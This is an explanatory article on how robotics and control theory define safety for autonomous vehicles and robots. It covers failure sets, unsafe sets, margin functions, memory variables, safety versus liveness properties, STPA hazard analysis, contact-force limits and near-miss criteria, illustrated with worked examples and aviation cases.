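# Failure Sets and Unsafe Sets: Defining Safety for Autonomous Robots and Vehicles

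## Safety-critical systems and unacceptable outcomes

A safety-critical system is one that can have an unacceptable outcome, meaning death, injury or severe damage. Airliners, nuclear reactors and pacemakers are long-standing examples, and driverless cars, delivery drones and walking robots are newer ones. People who build such machines need a definition of safety that they can compute with. The usual one in robotics and control theory uses two sets of states, where a state is a few numbers that describe the machine's situation. The failure set contains the states in which an unacceptable outcome has already happened. The unsafe set contains those states and also the states from which the machine can no longer prevent such an outcome. Defining either set requires judging which outcomes are unacceptable and choosing the numbers that describe the state.

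### Which systems are safety-critical

Robotics courses teach roughly the definition just given, with injury, loss of life and severe material damage as the typical reasons for calling an outcome unacceptable. Software engineers use a broader version. Knight (2002), in *Safety Critical Systems*, counts as safety-critical any system whose failure could have consequences "determined to be unacceptable". The telephone system qualifies because a long outage of the 911 emergency service will certainly lead to injury or death. A program that structural engineers rely on to check a bridge design also qualifies, because an error in it could produce a defective bridge. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses a similar definition, based on harm to users, the public or the environment, and lists traffic lights and water treatment alongside aircraft.

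Knight's definition does not list unacceptable outcomes, so somebody has to determine what they are. In industry, engineers draw up the list through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system can cause loss.

A mission-critical system, which may also be safety-critical, is one whose failure stops an organisation from doing what it set out to do. Examples are a bank's online service and the navigation computer of an uncrewed spacecraft. The same computer in a crewed capsule would be safety-critical, because people would die if it failed. Knight blurs this distinction somewhat by including substantial economic loss, and the phrase "severe material damage" in the robotics definition also leaves it a little unclear, since the loss of a Mars probe is very expensive but hurts nobody. This ambiguity has no practical effect for most robots that work near people.

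### A hard requirement with stated conditions

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods for keeping robots safe, treats safety in these systems as a hard requirement that designers may not trade for better performance. Mathematically, the designer optimises a performance score (journey time, energy use, passenger comfort), choosing only among ways of operating the machine that satisfy the safety condition.

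A designer could instead include collisions in the score as a penalty. If one collision counts as much as 10,000 lost minutes, a driving style that saves one minute on each of 20,000 trips but causes one extra collision gets a better score. A larger finite penalty only increases the time that must be saved to offset a collision, and an infinite penalty is equivalent to the hard requirement.

On its own, the safety requirement is easy to meet, because a robot that never moves will not hit anything. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype driverless cars that stopped trying to merge into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead. Performance therefore still matters, but only for choosing among safe behaviours.

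The National Academies committee holds that safety "cannot be compromised for other design considerations", but it also rejects the idea that a system is either safe or unsafe. On its account, every system carries some risk, and engineers achieve safety when the risk falls below a level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting. The Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline passenger would, and a military aircraft may carry more risk than a commercial one of the same type. For commercial jets in 2022, the fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights, so a person flying every day would wait about 25,000 years on average for a fatal accident.

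The two statements are compatible if one is about what the machine may give up while it operates and the other is about how sure anyone can be that the guarantee holds in the world. The machine may not give up safety for speed, but confidence in the guarantee is always a matter of degree.

A safety guarantee establishes the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures. Hsu and colleagues make this point in reply to the complaint that such guarantees demand an impossible absolute safety. Developers of driverless cars call these conditions the operational design domain. It may restrict the roads, the weather, the time of day or the surrounding traffic, and within it people can expect, and require, the system to work safely. A guarantee for a driverless taxi whose domain is dry city streets does not cover an icy motorway.

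The conditions also include one of two kinds of assumption about uncertainty. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance (anything that affects the system and is outside the robot's control) up to a stated bound. A probabilistic guarantee assumes that disturbances follow a known distribution and promises safety with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer picks. Hsu and colleagues find the probabilistic form suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where a rare bump may be acceptable, but worry about it for cars. A dangerous event may be so rare that it barely affects the statistics, and a car could fail every time it meets that event and still pass as statistically safe. A robust guarantee avoids this problem for events within its bound but offers nothing outside it, and a designer who sets the bound very wide may end up with a robot that never moves.

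Aviation regulators attach an explicit number. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes guidance on how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades each harmful condition by its severity. The worse the effect, the lower the probability the regulator allows:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
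|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

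The maximum allowed probability of a failure condition falls by a factor of one hundred with each step up in severity from "minor". "Extremely improbable" means that the condition is not expected to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type.

The figure of one in a billion comes from rough estimates. When British regulators certified Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes. Checking the sum over every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most one hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same arithmetic and reports that Europe's regulator plans to apply the figure to electric air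 taxis carrying passengers over cities.

No test programme could confirm such a number directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers have to calculate it from the failure rates of parts, and the result depends on the accuracy of those rates and on the assumption that the parts fail independently. The FAA seems well aware of this. It does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the condition can happen, and, with narrow exceptions, it allows no single fault to lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is. The agency argues for keeping the Concorde values because aircraft certified under them, with these other rules in force, have had an acceptable record.

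### A broken part and a failed system

The word "failure" has two meanings in this literature, for which the FAA uses separate terms. A *failure* is an event after which a component no longer functions as intended. A *failure condition* is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that one or more failures or errors contributed to. Reliability engineers mostly study component failures. In the definitions of the failure set and the unsafe set, "failure" always means that the whole system is in an unacceptable state, whether or not any component has failed.

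Gresham College traces the confusion between safety and reliability to early chemical plants and refineries, which people controlled by hand with valves, switches and gauges. Accidents there commonly began with a corroded pipe or a stuck valve, so the safety of the plant did depend on the reliability of each component. A machine that runs on software and sensors can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable.

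A part can break without causing harm. In 2022 the inclinometer on Ingenuity, NASA's small helicopter on Mars, stopped working. The flight software needed this sensor's measurement of the direction of gravity before take-off to work out how the helicopter was tilted. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* explains that accelerometers in another sensor could supply a slightly less accurate estimate. Before the landing, the team had written a software patch for this case, which replaced the dead sensor's garbage data with the substitute readings. Ingenuity then made its 29th flight and covered 179 metres, according to Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022).

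Harm can also come from equipment that works as specified. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. According to the official report, republished by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the thrust reversers could deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. The spoilers, wing panels that help to slow the aircraft, needed either the same condition or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. These rules keep the equipment from deploying in the air. The right gear touched the runway first, and the left followed nine seconds later, 755 metres further on. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One crew member and one passenger died.

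The pilots had come in fast because of a wind-shear warning, and according to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* the flight manual prescribed the extra speed. Other factors complicate the example, since three of the four main tyres were considerably worn and the aircraft aquaplaned near the end. But the nine-second delay came from logic that worked as its designers had specified.

Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering* nevertheless attributes the accident partly to "a failure of the control software". This is wrong in the component sense of "failure" but defensible in the system sense. The University of Washington's *Critical Systems Engineering*, a set of lecture slides adapted from Sommerville, emphasizes that "failure" of a critical system does not mean failure to conform to a specification. Car makers have a separate standard for this second kind of danger, ISO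 21448, which covers vehicles that operate as intended but meet a situation beyond their capabilities.

A broken part still affects the safety of the whole machine because it changes what the machine can do. A car that loses half its braking force has the same position and speed as a moment before, but it needs more room to stop.

### A car and a wall

The remaining terms are easiest to define with a simple example. A car drives straight towards a wall, and the unacceptable outcome is that it hits the wall.

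The *state* is a list of quantities sufficient to predict how the system will behave next. Here it has two entries, the distance to the wall *s* and the speed *v*. Distance alone is not enough, because a parked car ten metres from a wall will behave differently from a car moving at 70 km/h at the same spot. The state excludes the car's colour, which doesn't help the prediction. In Hsu and colleagues' definition, the state describes the environment as well as the robot, so a pedestrian in front of the wall would add their position and speed to it.

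The *control* is whatever the robot can adjust from moment to moment. Here it is the braking *u*, which ranges from 0 to 8 metres per second squared (m/s²), roughly the most a car can manage on dry asphalt. The *disturbance* is the braking *d* lost on a wet road, which is at most 2 m/s² and never more than *u*. Other disturbances include wind, worn motors and any error in the model.

The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state, the control and the disturbance. Over a short time step Δt, and as long as the car is moving:

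- new distance = *s* − *v* Δt
- new speed = *v* − (*u* − *d*) Δt

Suppose a car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), braking fully on a dry road. With a step of a tenth of a second, the state goes from (50, 20) to (48, 19.2) and then to (46.08, 18.4). These formulas treat the speed as constant during each step, so they are accurate only when the step is short. Hsu and colleagues warn that safety must also hold between steps. With a step of one second, the calculated car would move 20 metres in the first step and could pass over a pedestrian without any calculated state showing a collision.

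A *policy* is a rule that chooses the control based on the current state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states that results from a starting state, a policy and any disturbances. If the car is 50 metres from the wall and approaching it at 20 m/s, the policy "brake fully at once" stops it 25 metres short on a dry road. Braking gently at 2 m/s² is more comfortable, but the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s, so a hard safety requirement rules that policy out regardless of comfort.

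The designer's problem can now be written in one line. With *x*ₖ for the state at step *k*, π for the policy, *J* for the performance cost (lower is better) and *F* for the failure set:

minimise *J*(*x*₀, π) over all policies π, subject to *x*ₖ ∉ *F* for every *k* ≥ 0 and every permitted disturbance.

Whether a policy satisfies the requirement can depend on the operational design domain. A driver in a hurry might keep going at 20 m/s and brake fully once a wall is 30 metres away. On a dry road, the car stops in 25 metres, 5 metres short of the wall. On a wet road, where braking falls to 6 m/s², it needs just over 33 metres and hits the wall at about 6 m/s. From this starting state, the late-braking policy therefore satisfies the requirement if the domain includes only dry roads, but violates it if the domain includes wet ones.

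## The failure set

The *failure set* *F* contains the states in which the unacceptable outcome has already happened. It is a region of the *state space*, the set of all states the system could be in. For the car and the wall, the state space is a plane with the distance *s* on one axis and the speed *v* on the other, and *F* is the part where *s* ≤ 0. The model allows negative distances because its dynamics formulas don't include the wall. The rest of the state space is the *constraint set* *F*ᶜ, where the car must stay.

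Hsu and colleagues give several examples of failures, including a driverless car leaving the highway, which corresponds to a region of positions, and a robotic prosthesis forcing a joint past its range of motion, which corresponds to a region of joint angles. Manufacturers, regulators and users can disagree about which outcomes belong in *F*, but the mathematics is the same whichever they choose.

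### The margin function

Nobody can list the states in *F* one by one when distance and speed vary continuously. Engineers instead choose a *margin function* *g*, which gives every state a number that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it:

*F* = { *x* : *g*(*x*) < 0 }

The standard choice for collisions is the signed distance to the obstacle. Outside the obstacle it is the ordinary distance to the surface, and inside it is minus the distance back out to the surface. For a round pillar of radius 1 metre centred at the point (5, 0), a robot small enough to count as a point, at position (*a*, *b*), has the margin

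*g* = √((*a* − 5)² + *b*²) − 1.

At (2, 4) the robot is 5 metres from the pillar's centre, so the margin is 4 metres. At (5, 0.5) the margin is −0.5 metres, which puts the robot half a metre inside the pillar and therefore in *F*. A round robot with a radius of 0.3 metres needs 0.3 metres more room, so its margin at (2, 4) is 3.7 metres.

For other shapes, the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the smallest signed distance over all points of the robot's body. Suppose the centre of a robot 1.2 metres long and 0.6 metres wide is half a metre from the pillar's surface. The robot's front is 10 centimetres inside the pillar if it faces the pillar, but its side is 20 centimetres from the surface if it stands side-on. The robot's heading therefore has to be part of the state, and *F* becomes a region in three dimensions.

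Many margin functions describe the same failure set, because only the sign defines *F*. Dropping the square root gives (*a* − 5)² + *b*² − 1, which has the same sign everywhere but equals 24 at the point where the signed distance is 4. The size of the number matters for computation, and the signed distance helps there because it changes by at most one metre for each metre the robot moves. Any set of states also has a signed distance, as *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) points out. For failures that are hard to put into a formula, such as a spill on the floor, engineers can train a neural network to estimate the margin.

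A yes-or-no test would define *F* just as well, but the number gives a computer something to optimise. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) describes this as converting a "game of kind" (do not hit the obstacle) into a "game of degree" (stay as far from it as possible).

States with a margin of exactly zero can be counted as failures or not. The dissertation leaves them out of *F* because its distances already include a buffer, so at zero the robot has used up the buffer but has not yet touched anything. Hirsch and colleagues want obstacles to include their boundary, because otherwise the theorems that connect margins to unavoidable failure can give wrong answers there. They also think practitioners need not worry much about this choice, which seems right, since no sensor can distinguish a margin of zero from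 a margin of a micrometre.

### Several failures at once

Most robots can fail in more than one way. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built a driving assistant for a racing simulator and put two kinds of state into its failure set: the car is outside the track, or it is touching another car. Each failure can have its own margin function, and the combined margin is the smaller of the two:

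*g*(*x*) = min( *g*₁(*x*), *g*₂(*x*) )

The minimum of the two margins is negative exactly when at least one of them is negative, so the combined failure set is the union of the separate failure sets. This works for any number of failures.

*Principles of Safe Autonomy* (Mitra, 2026), a set of university course notes, gives the example of a car that must stay in its lane and keep a minimum gap to the car ahead. The lane margin is half the lane's width minus the car's distance from the centreline, and the gap margin is the actual gap minus the required one. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the required gap is 5 metres. A car half a metre off centre and 8 metres behind the next car has a lane margin of 1.25 metres and a gap margin of 3 metres. Its combined margin is the smaller of the two, 1.25 metres. If the gap shrinks to 4 metres, the gap margin becomes −1 metre, and the car is in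 *F* even though it is still well inside its lane.

Some failures require two conditions to hold at once. Air traffic safety analysts count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. These conditions are combined by taking the maximum, max(*d*ₕ − 500, *d*ᵥ − 100), where *d*ₕ and *d*ᵥ are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. For two aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally and 400 feet apart vertically, the maximum is max(−200, 300) = 300, which is positive, so no failure has occurred.

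Combined margins often mix units. If Mitra's car must also obey a speed limit, its third margin is in kilometres per hour, and the minimum compares kilometres per hour with metres. The sign is still correct, so *F* is too, but the size of the minimum no longer means much. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same problem in automated testing, where the quantity with the largest numbers can dominate the measure of safety. Dividing each margin by its typical range helps if the range is known in advance.

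### What the failure set ignores

Membership in *F* depends only on the present state, not on what caused it. A driverless car that a lorry pushes into a barrier is in the same failure state as one that steers itself into the barrier. Investigators and courts care about the difference, so they need information that *F* does not contain.

*F* also does not depend on the robot's dynamics, such as how well it can steer or brake. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) stress this point in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, and contrast *F* with the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which does change with the dynamics. The car one metre from the wall at 20 m/s has a margin of one metre and is in the constraint set, although it will hit the wall about a twentieth of a second later whatever the driver does. Such states belong to the larger unsafe set.

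Because of this independence, a sports car and a loaded van of the same shape have the same failure set on the same street, and *F* stays correct when the brakes wear out or the road freezes. The failure set does depend on the robot's shape, as the pillar example shows, because a longer robot touches things sooner.

The definition of failure can still include speed. A robot that docks with a charging station has to touch it, so its designer might define failure as contact at more than 0.2 m/s. This failure set depends on the robot's velocity but not on how well it brakes.

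### Failures that depend on duration or order

Suppose a hospital allows its delivery robot to pass through a fire exit but not to block it for more than 30 seconds. The robot's state lists its position, heading and speed. If the robot stops in the doorway, its state is the same after 5 seconds as after 35, so any set of such states must contain both moments or neither. If *F* contains the doorway, the robot can never go through it, and if *F* leaves the doorway out, the robot can block it indefinitely.

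The repair is to add a timer τ to the state. At each time step,

- if the robot is in the doorway, new τ = τ + Δ*t*
- otherwise, new τ = 0

The failure set is now { (*x*, τ) : τ > 30 }, an ordinary region of a state space with one more dimension. Its margin is 30 − τ, which we combine with the collision margin by taking the minimum, as with any other margin.

The timer's rule is part of the definition of failure. With the rule above, a robot could reset the timer by rolling out of the doorway for a tenth of a second every half minute, and it would never fail. A designer who wants to limit the total time can let the timer run without resetting it. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) uses this kind of limit. A robot crosses a hazard region on its way to a goal, and time spent inside uses up part of a safety budget. Two routes that each stay within the budget cross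 at one point. A robot that reaches the crossing by one route and leaves by the other can exceed the budget, so its position alone does not determine what it may do next. Adding the remaining budget to the state solves this problem.

Road traffic has similar rules. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America formalise a rule for a car that has lost its safe following distance. The car may still accelerate, up to a limit, for a short response time, and must then brake at a stated minimum rate or harder until the distance is safe again. Whether an accelerating car breaks the rule depends on how long ago the distance became unsafe.

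Rules about order need a different kind of memory. If a robot must disinfect its gripper between patients, one extra bit is enough. The bit switches to 1 when the gripper lets go of a patient and back to 0 after disinfection, and *F* contains every state in which the gripper touches a patient while the bit is 1. *An introduction to model checking* gives the example of a lift that must never pass a floor with a pending request, so its state has to include the pending requests, which have 1,024 possible combinations for ten floors. If the lift also had to serve requests in the order people made them, the state would have to include the whole queue, and ten floors allow nearly ten million different queues.

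*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) in effect gives a general method. It describes a rule with an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads the system's states one after another and changes its own internal state as it goes. For the rules the paper calls safety properties, a violation occurs when the automaton has no permitted move. An engineer can therefore add the automaton's internal state to the robot's state and put into *F* every combination from which no move exists. The disinfection bit is a small automaton of this kind, and so is the 30-second timer if it counts in whole steps.

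Adding memory increases computation. Exact methods for working out which states lead to failure need time and storage that grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as Oh and colleagues note. With 100 grid values per variable, a robot with three variables has a million grid points. Adding a timer raises this to 100 million, while adding a single bit instead only doubles it to two million. Designers therefore look for the smallest memory that is sufficient. *History-Aware Control Barrier Functionals with Nonsingular Fading-Memory Kernels* (2026), for example, constrains a weighted value of the past safety margin, with weights that fade over time, in addition to the usual constraint on the present margin.

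### Failures of whole trajectories

Engineers who test systems in simulation often define failure without a failure set. In Corso and colleagues' survey, a safety property is a condition on a whole trajectory, and a failure is any trajectory that violates it. Testers usually write the condition in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One of the survey's examples requires a vehicle to get within 10 feet of its goal at some time in the next 100 seconds. Another is the rule about near mid-air collisions, which must hold at all times.

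Hirsch and colleagues use the same idea in control theory. They define failure modes as a set of trajectories. In the special case of hitting an obstacle, the set contains every trajectory that is inside the obstacle at some moment.

A trajectory can have a margin too, which the testing literature calls *robustness*. It is negative if the trajectory violates the condition, and its size indicates by how much. For "always stay out of *F*", the robustness is the smallest value of *g* along the trajectory. For "eventually reach the target", it is the largest value along the trajectory of a margin that is positive inside the target. Testers can search for disturbances that make the robustness negative. When failures are rare, this is much faster than trying disturbances at random.

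| Requirement | Added to the state | Failure set | Margin of a whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch the pillar | Nothing | Signed distance < 0 | Smallest signed distance along the way |
| No near mid-air collision | Nothing | max(*d*ₕ − 500, *d*ᵥ − 100) < 0 | Smallest value of that maximum |
| Never block the exit for more than 30 s | Timer τ | 30 − τ < 0 | Largest distance from the doorway in each 30 s stretch, then the smallest of these |
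| Get within 10 ft of the goal in 100 s | Clock and a note of arrival | Clock past 100 with no arrival | Largest value of 10 − distance to goal in the first 100 s |

The trajectory form needs no extra variables because the record of the run already contains the history. That suits a tester, who judges a run after it has ended. A robot has to choose its next action during the run, and whether it may stay in the doorway for another second depends on how long it has been there. The timer records that duration, the only part of the history the robot needs, so it doesn't have to store and search the last 30 seconds of its trajectory.

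Some systems state safety requirements in logic and then compute with sets of states. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) writes traffic rules, such as those about stop lines, in temporal logic and adds collision avoidance by default. It then uses an automaton to work out which states a car can reach without breaking these rules.

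Every failure set defines a trajectory failure, which consists of all the trajectories that enter the set. A trajectory failure can be expressed as a failure set only if the state includes enough memory of the past, and for some rules no fixed amount of memory is enough. For example, the rule "serve any number of requests in the order they arrive" requires a queue with no maximum length.

### Variables missing from the state

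The owner of a household robot considers it unacceptable for the robot to turn an open shopping bag upside down. The robot's state includes the bag's position and tilt but not whether the bag is open, so an open bag and a closed bag can have the same state when upside down. Including that state in *F* forbids the robot from turning closed bags over too, while leaving it out allows the robot to spill the groceries.

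The robot can compute a timer from its own past positions, but it cannot tell from past positions and tilts whether somebody closed the bag. The designer has to add a variable for whether the bag is closed, and the robot needs a camera or some other way to estimate it.

A state is usually defined as the quantities needed to predict what the system will do next. To define failure, the state must also include whatever is needed to decide whether a failure has occurred. For example, two parcels of the same size and weight move in the same way, but dropping one that contains glassware may be a failure, while dropping one that contains towels may not. Failure can also depend on the action. If hard braking injures standing passengers on a bus, the bus's state has to include its acceleration. Qadri and colleagues allow for this by letting a constraint depend on the action as well as the state.

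A guarantee that a robot will stay out of *F* covers only failures that can be described with the variables used to define *F*. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about every way of representing safety, and regards extending guarantees beyond collisions and contact forces as an open problem. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) partly addresses this problem by treating the true failure set as something in a person's mind. That set includes spills and caution tape as well as the floor plan, and it can change while the robot works.

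### Safety properties and goals

A *safety property* requires that something bad, such as hitting the car ahead, never happens. A *goal*, which computer scientists call a *liveness property*, requires that something good, such as catching up with the car ahead, eventually happens.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the distinction between safety and liveness. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences.

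- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that is in *P*.

Once a car has hit the wall, nothing it does later can make the run collision-free. A robot that has wandered for a year without delivering its parcel may still deliver it tomorrow. One recorded run can therefore prove that a system violates a safety property, but no finite test can prove that it violates a goal. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the parcel without hitting anyone" combines the safety property of never hitting anyone with the liveness property of eventually delivering the parcel.

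A deadline turns a goal into a safety property. One of Mitra's requirements is that a car entering an intersection should leave it within 20 seconds. If the car is still there after 20 seconds, it has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) treats deadlines as failure sets in this way. It adds a clock to the state and defines two failure regions, one for entering a forbidden area at any time and one for being outside the target when the clock reaches the limit. It then considers only runs that have not visited the target earlier, since otherwise a robot that arrived early and moved on would count as late.

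A robot that never moves can satisfy a safety property, so Randour, in the lecture notes *Linear temporal logic*, calls for a goal as well. Whether doing nothing is enough depends on the surroundings and on *F*. Hsu and colleagues say it is enough in static environments, but a car stopped on a motorway may soon be hit. If *F* includes the 30-second rule, a robot that stops in the fire exit and stays there violates the safety property, while one that stays in its charging corner still satisfies it.

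A deadline belongs in *F* only when the delay is itself unacceptable, as with a blocked fire exit. *F* does not rank failures, so if it included every task's deadline, a parcel one second late would count as a failure just as an injured patient does, and a robot that could avoid only one of them would have no basis for choosing the late parcel. In Hsu and colleagues' formulation, the task stays in the performance score, where the robot can weigh a late parcel against other parts of the score.

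## Choosing what counts as failure for vehicles and robots in use

The mathematics works for any failure set, so it does not help engineers choose one. They start from the harms people want to prevent and must turn them into conditions on quantities the machine can measure or estimate. Most disagreements are about whether to define failure as the harm itself or as some earlier state that can lead to it.

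### From losses to constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an established form of hazard analysis, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) give practical directions for it in the *STPA Handbook*. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), STPA covers accidents that start with a broken part and accidents in which no component has failed, such as the Warsaw landing.

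The analysis begins with *losses*, meaning harm to something that stakeholders value. Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, reprints the handbook's examples: death or injury, damage to the vehicle, damage to objects outside it, loss of the mission and loss of customer satisfaction. The last two go beyond safety, so before defining *F* a designer has to decide which losses belong in it and which belong in the performance score. The handbook also advises analysts to record any losses they deliberately exclude, so that if one later occurs, people can see that it was left out on purpose.

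A *hazard* is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the environment is bad enough. *UniSTPA* (2025) lists hazards for a driver-assistance system that follows a route through city streets. They include failing to hold the correct lane position, not keeping a safe distance from other road users, driving outside the operational design domain and responding wrongly to traffic signals, all of which can occur without a collision.

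Each hazard becomes a *constraint*, usually by turning it around: the car must keep a safe distance. STPA leaves constraints in words, so a designer who wants a failure set still has to write a margin function for each one. Three of the hazards above could give the following:

| Hazard | Constraint | Possible margin function |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to another road user | Keep at least the required gap | Actual gap − required gap |
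| Outside the operational design domain | Do not enter water deeper than 10 cm | 10 cm − depth of water at the wheels |
| Wrong response to a traffic signal | Do not cross the stop line on red | Distance to the stop line while the light is red, otherwise a positive constant |

The margin for the traffic signal is wrong as it stands. If a car crosses the line on green and the light then turns red, the margin becomes negative although the car broke no rule. The state also needs to record the colour of the light when the car crossed, which is another case of adding memory. The error is easy to miss when the constraint is written in words, because readers fill in the missing detail.

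In the remaining steps of STPA, analysts study how a system gets into a hazard. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part, and check whether giving, omitting or mistiming each command could cause a hazard. Examples of such *unsafe control actions* are failing to brake for a closed lane and braking hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The analysts then look for possible causes, such as a dirty sensor or a wrong assumption about what other drivers will do. This can expose hazards that the original list missed.

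Two car industry standards divide these causes between them. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and situations beyond a working vehicle's capabilities. Both standards describe how manufacturers should search for hazards and show that they have dealt with them, but neither contains a ready-made failure set.

### Hazards compared with failures and unsafe states

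*E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to the ethics of AI systems, sorts states into loss states, hazard states (in which no loss has occurred but one could follow) and safe states. The loss states correspond to *F*, provided that *F* contains only the harms themselves. The hazard states are similar to the rest of the unsafe set but can include states outside it, because the unsafe set is defined using only the disturbances that the designer has allowed for. A state is a hazard if some bad environment would turn it into a loss, even if the designer considers that environment too unlikely to guard against.

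Suppose one car follows another 15 metres behind, both at 20 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the following car takes one second to react. If the leading car brakes fully, the following car travels 20 metres before it starts to brake, and it crashes. The short gap is therefore a hazard, but whether it is also in the unsafe set depends on how hard the designer assumes the leading car may brake. The state is unsafe if the designer allows for full braking. If the designer assumes that the leading car never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the state is safe, because the following car can keep the gap from falling below about 11 metres.

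Hazards also tend to arise before a car enters the unsafe set. VTT, a Finnish research organisation, describes a hazard as a precursor to a loss that designers can eliminate or control. Once a car is in the unsafe set, a sufficiently bad disturbance will take it into *F* whatever the car does. People write down what counts as a hazard, whereas the boundary of the unsafe set follows from *F*, the dynamics and the permitted disturbances. Worn brakes therefore enlarge the unsafe set, but a hazard written as "less than 15 metres behind another car" stays the same until somebody revises it.

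A designer can either put only the losses into *F* and compute which states lead to them, or put a hazard into *F* directly. Including the hazard makes failure easier to check and less dependent on an accurate model, but it also forbids states that are usually harmless.

### Contact that is not a failure

Collision is the standard example of failure in robotics, but collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, are allowed to touch them. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, describes the criterion in ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for such robots. A collision counts as safe if the contact force stays below thresholds that depend on the part of the body and are based on research into when people begin to feel pain. Brief impacts and sustained squeezing have separate limits. For a hand, the specification allows about 140 newtons of sustained force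 and twice that in a brief impact. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the requirements for collaborative work.

The margin function is then the permitted force minus the actual force, and the state has to include which part of the person's body the robot is touching. Vorndamme and colleagues explain that the first phase of an impact is too fast for the robot's controller to reduce the force, so the robot can keep the force within the limit only by moving slowly enough beforehand. A robot arm that is moving too fast and too close to somebody's hand to slow down in time is already in the unsafe set, although it has touched nobody.

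Stopping does not always help either. According to Vorndamme and colleagues, most real injuries, especially fatal ones, come from the crushing that follows the first impact, which is why an immediate stop is the only collision reaction in the standards. But a robot that stops while pressing a person against a table keeps them clamped, so a designer who counts every stationary robot as safe would miss this failure.

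In KANBrief's *How can European standards address physical contact between robots and human beings?* (2015), specialists from INRS, the French institute for occupational safety, called the idea that involuntary contact is tolerable under certain conditions "untenable". They pointed out that European machinery law defines health to include mental effects, and asked how anyone would measure the stress of repeatedly dodging a robot or fearing that it will hit you. They thought force limits could only supplement measures that prevent contact. The disagreement is about which losses to count. A force limit can represent pain and injury fairly well, but if fear also counts as a loss, a robot can fail without touching anyone, and the margin would have to depend on how quickly and how closely the robot approaches.

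Failure without a collision happens on the road too. In 2026 a flood carried off a driverless taxi.

### Near misses as stand-ins

Aviation analysts often count a failure well before contact. They use the near mid-air collision described earlier, with its limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as a stand-in for a collision. Real mid-air collisions are so rare that an engineer comparing two collision-avoidance systems might see hardly any, even in a very large number of simulated flights, but near misses are frequent enough to count.

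A near miss also takes fewer state variables to define than a collision. Checking whether two wings touch requires the shape, heading and bank angle of both aircraft, while their relative position is enough to identify a near miss. Since any colliding aircraft are also within the near-miss distances, a system that prevents every near miss also prevents every collision.

Counting every near miss as a failure includes many harmless encounters, and the same distance carries a different collision risk for different aircraft. As a rough illustration, suppose two aircraft of the same type pass each other head-on, and every relative position within the near-miss limits is equally likely. Seen from the front, the near-miss region is 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet high. Two Cessna 172s, small propeller planes about 36 feet wide and 9 feet high, collide only if their centres pass within 36 feet horizontally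 and 9 feet vertically, which happens in about 0.6% of these near misses. For two Airbus A380s, about 262 feet wide and 79 feet high, the figure is about 41%. Treating each aircraft as a solid rectangle makes both figures somewhat too high, but it does not explain the large difference between them.

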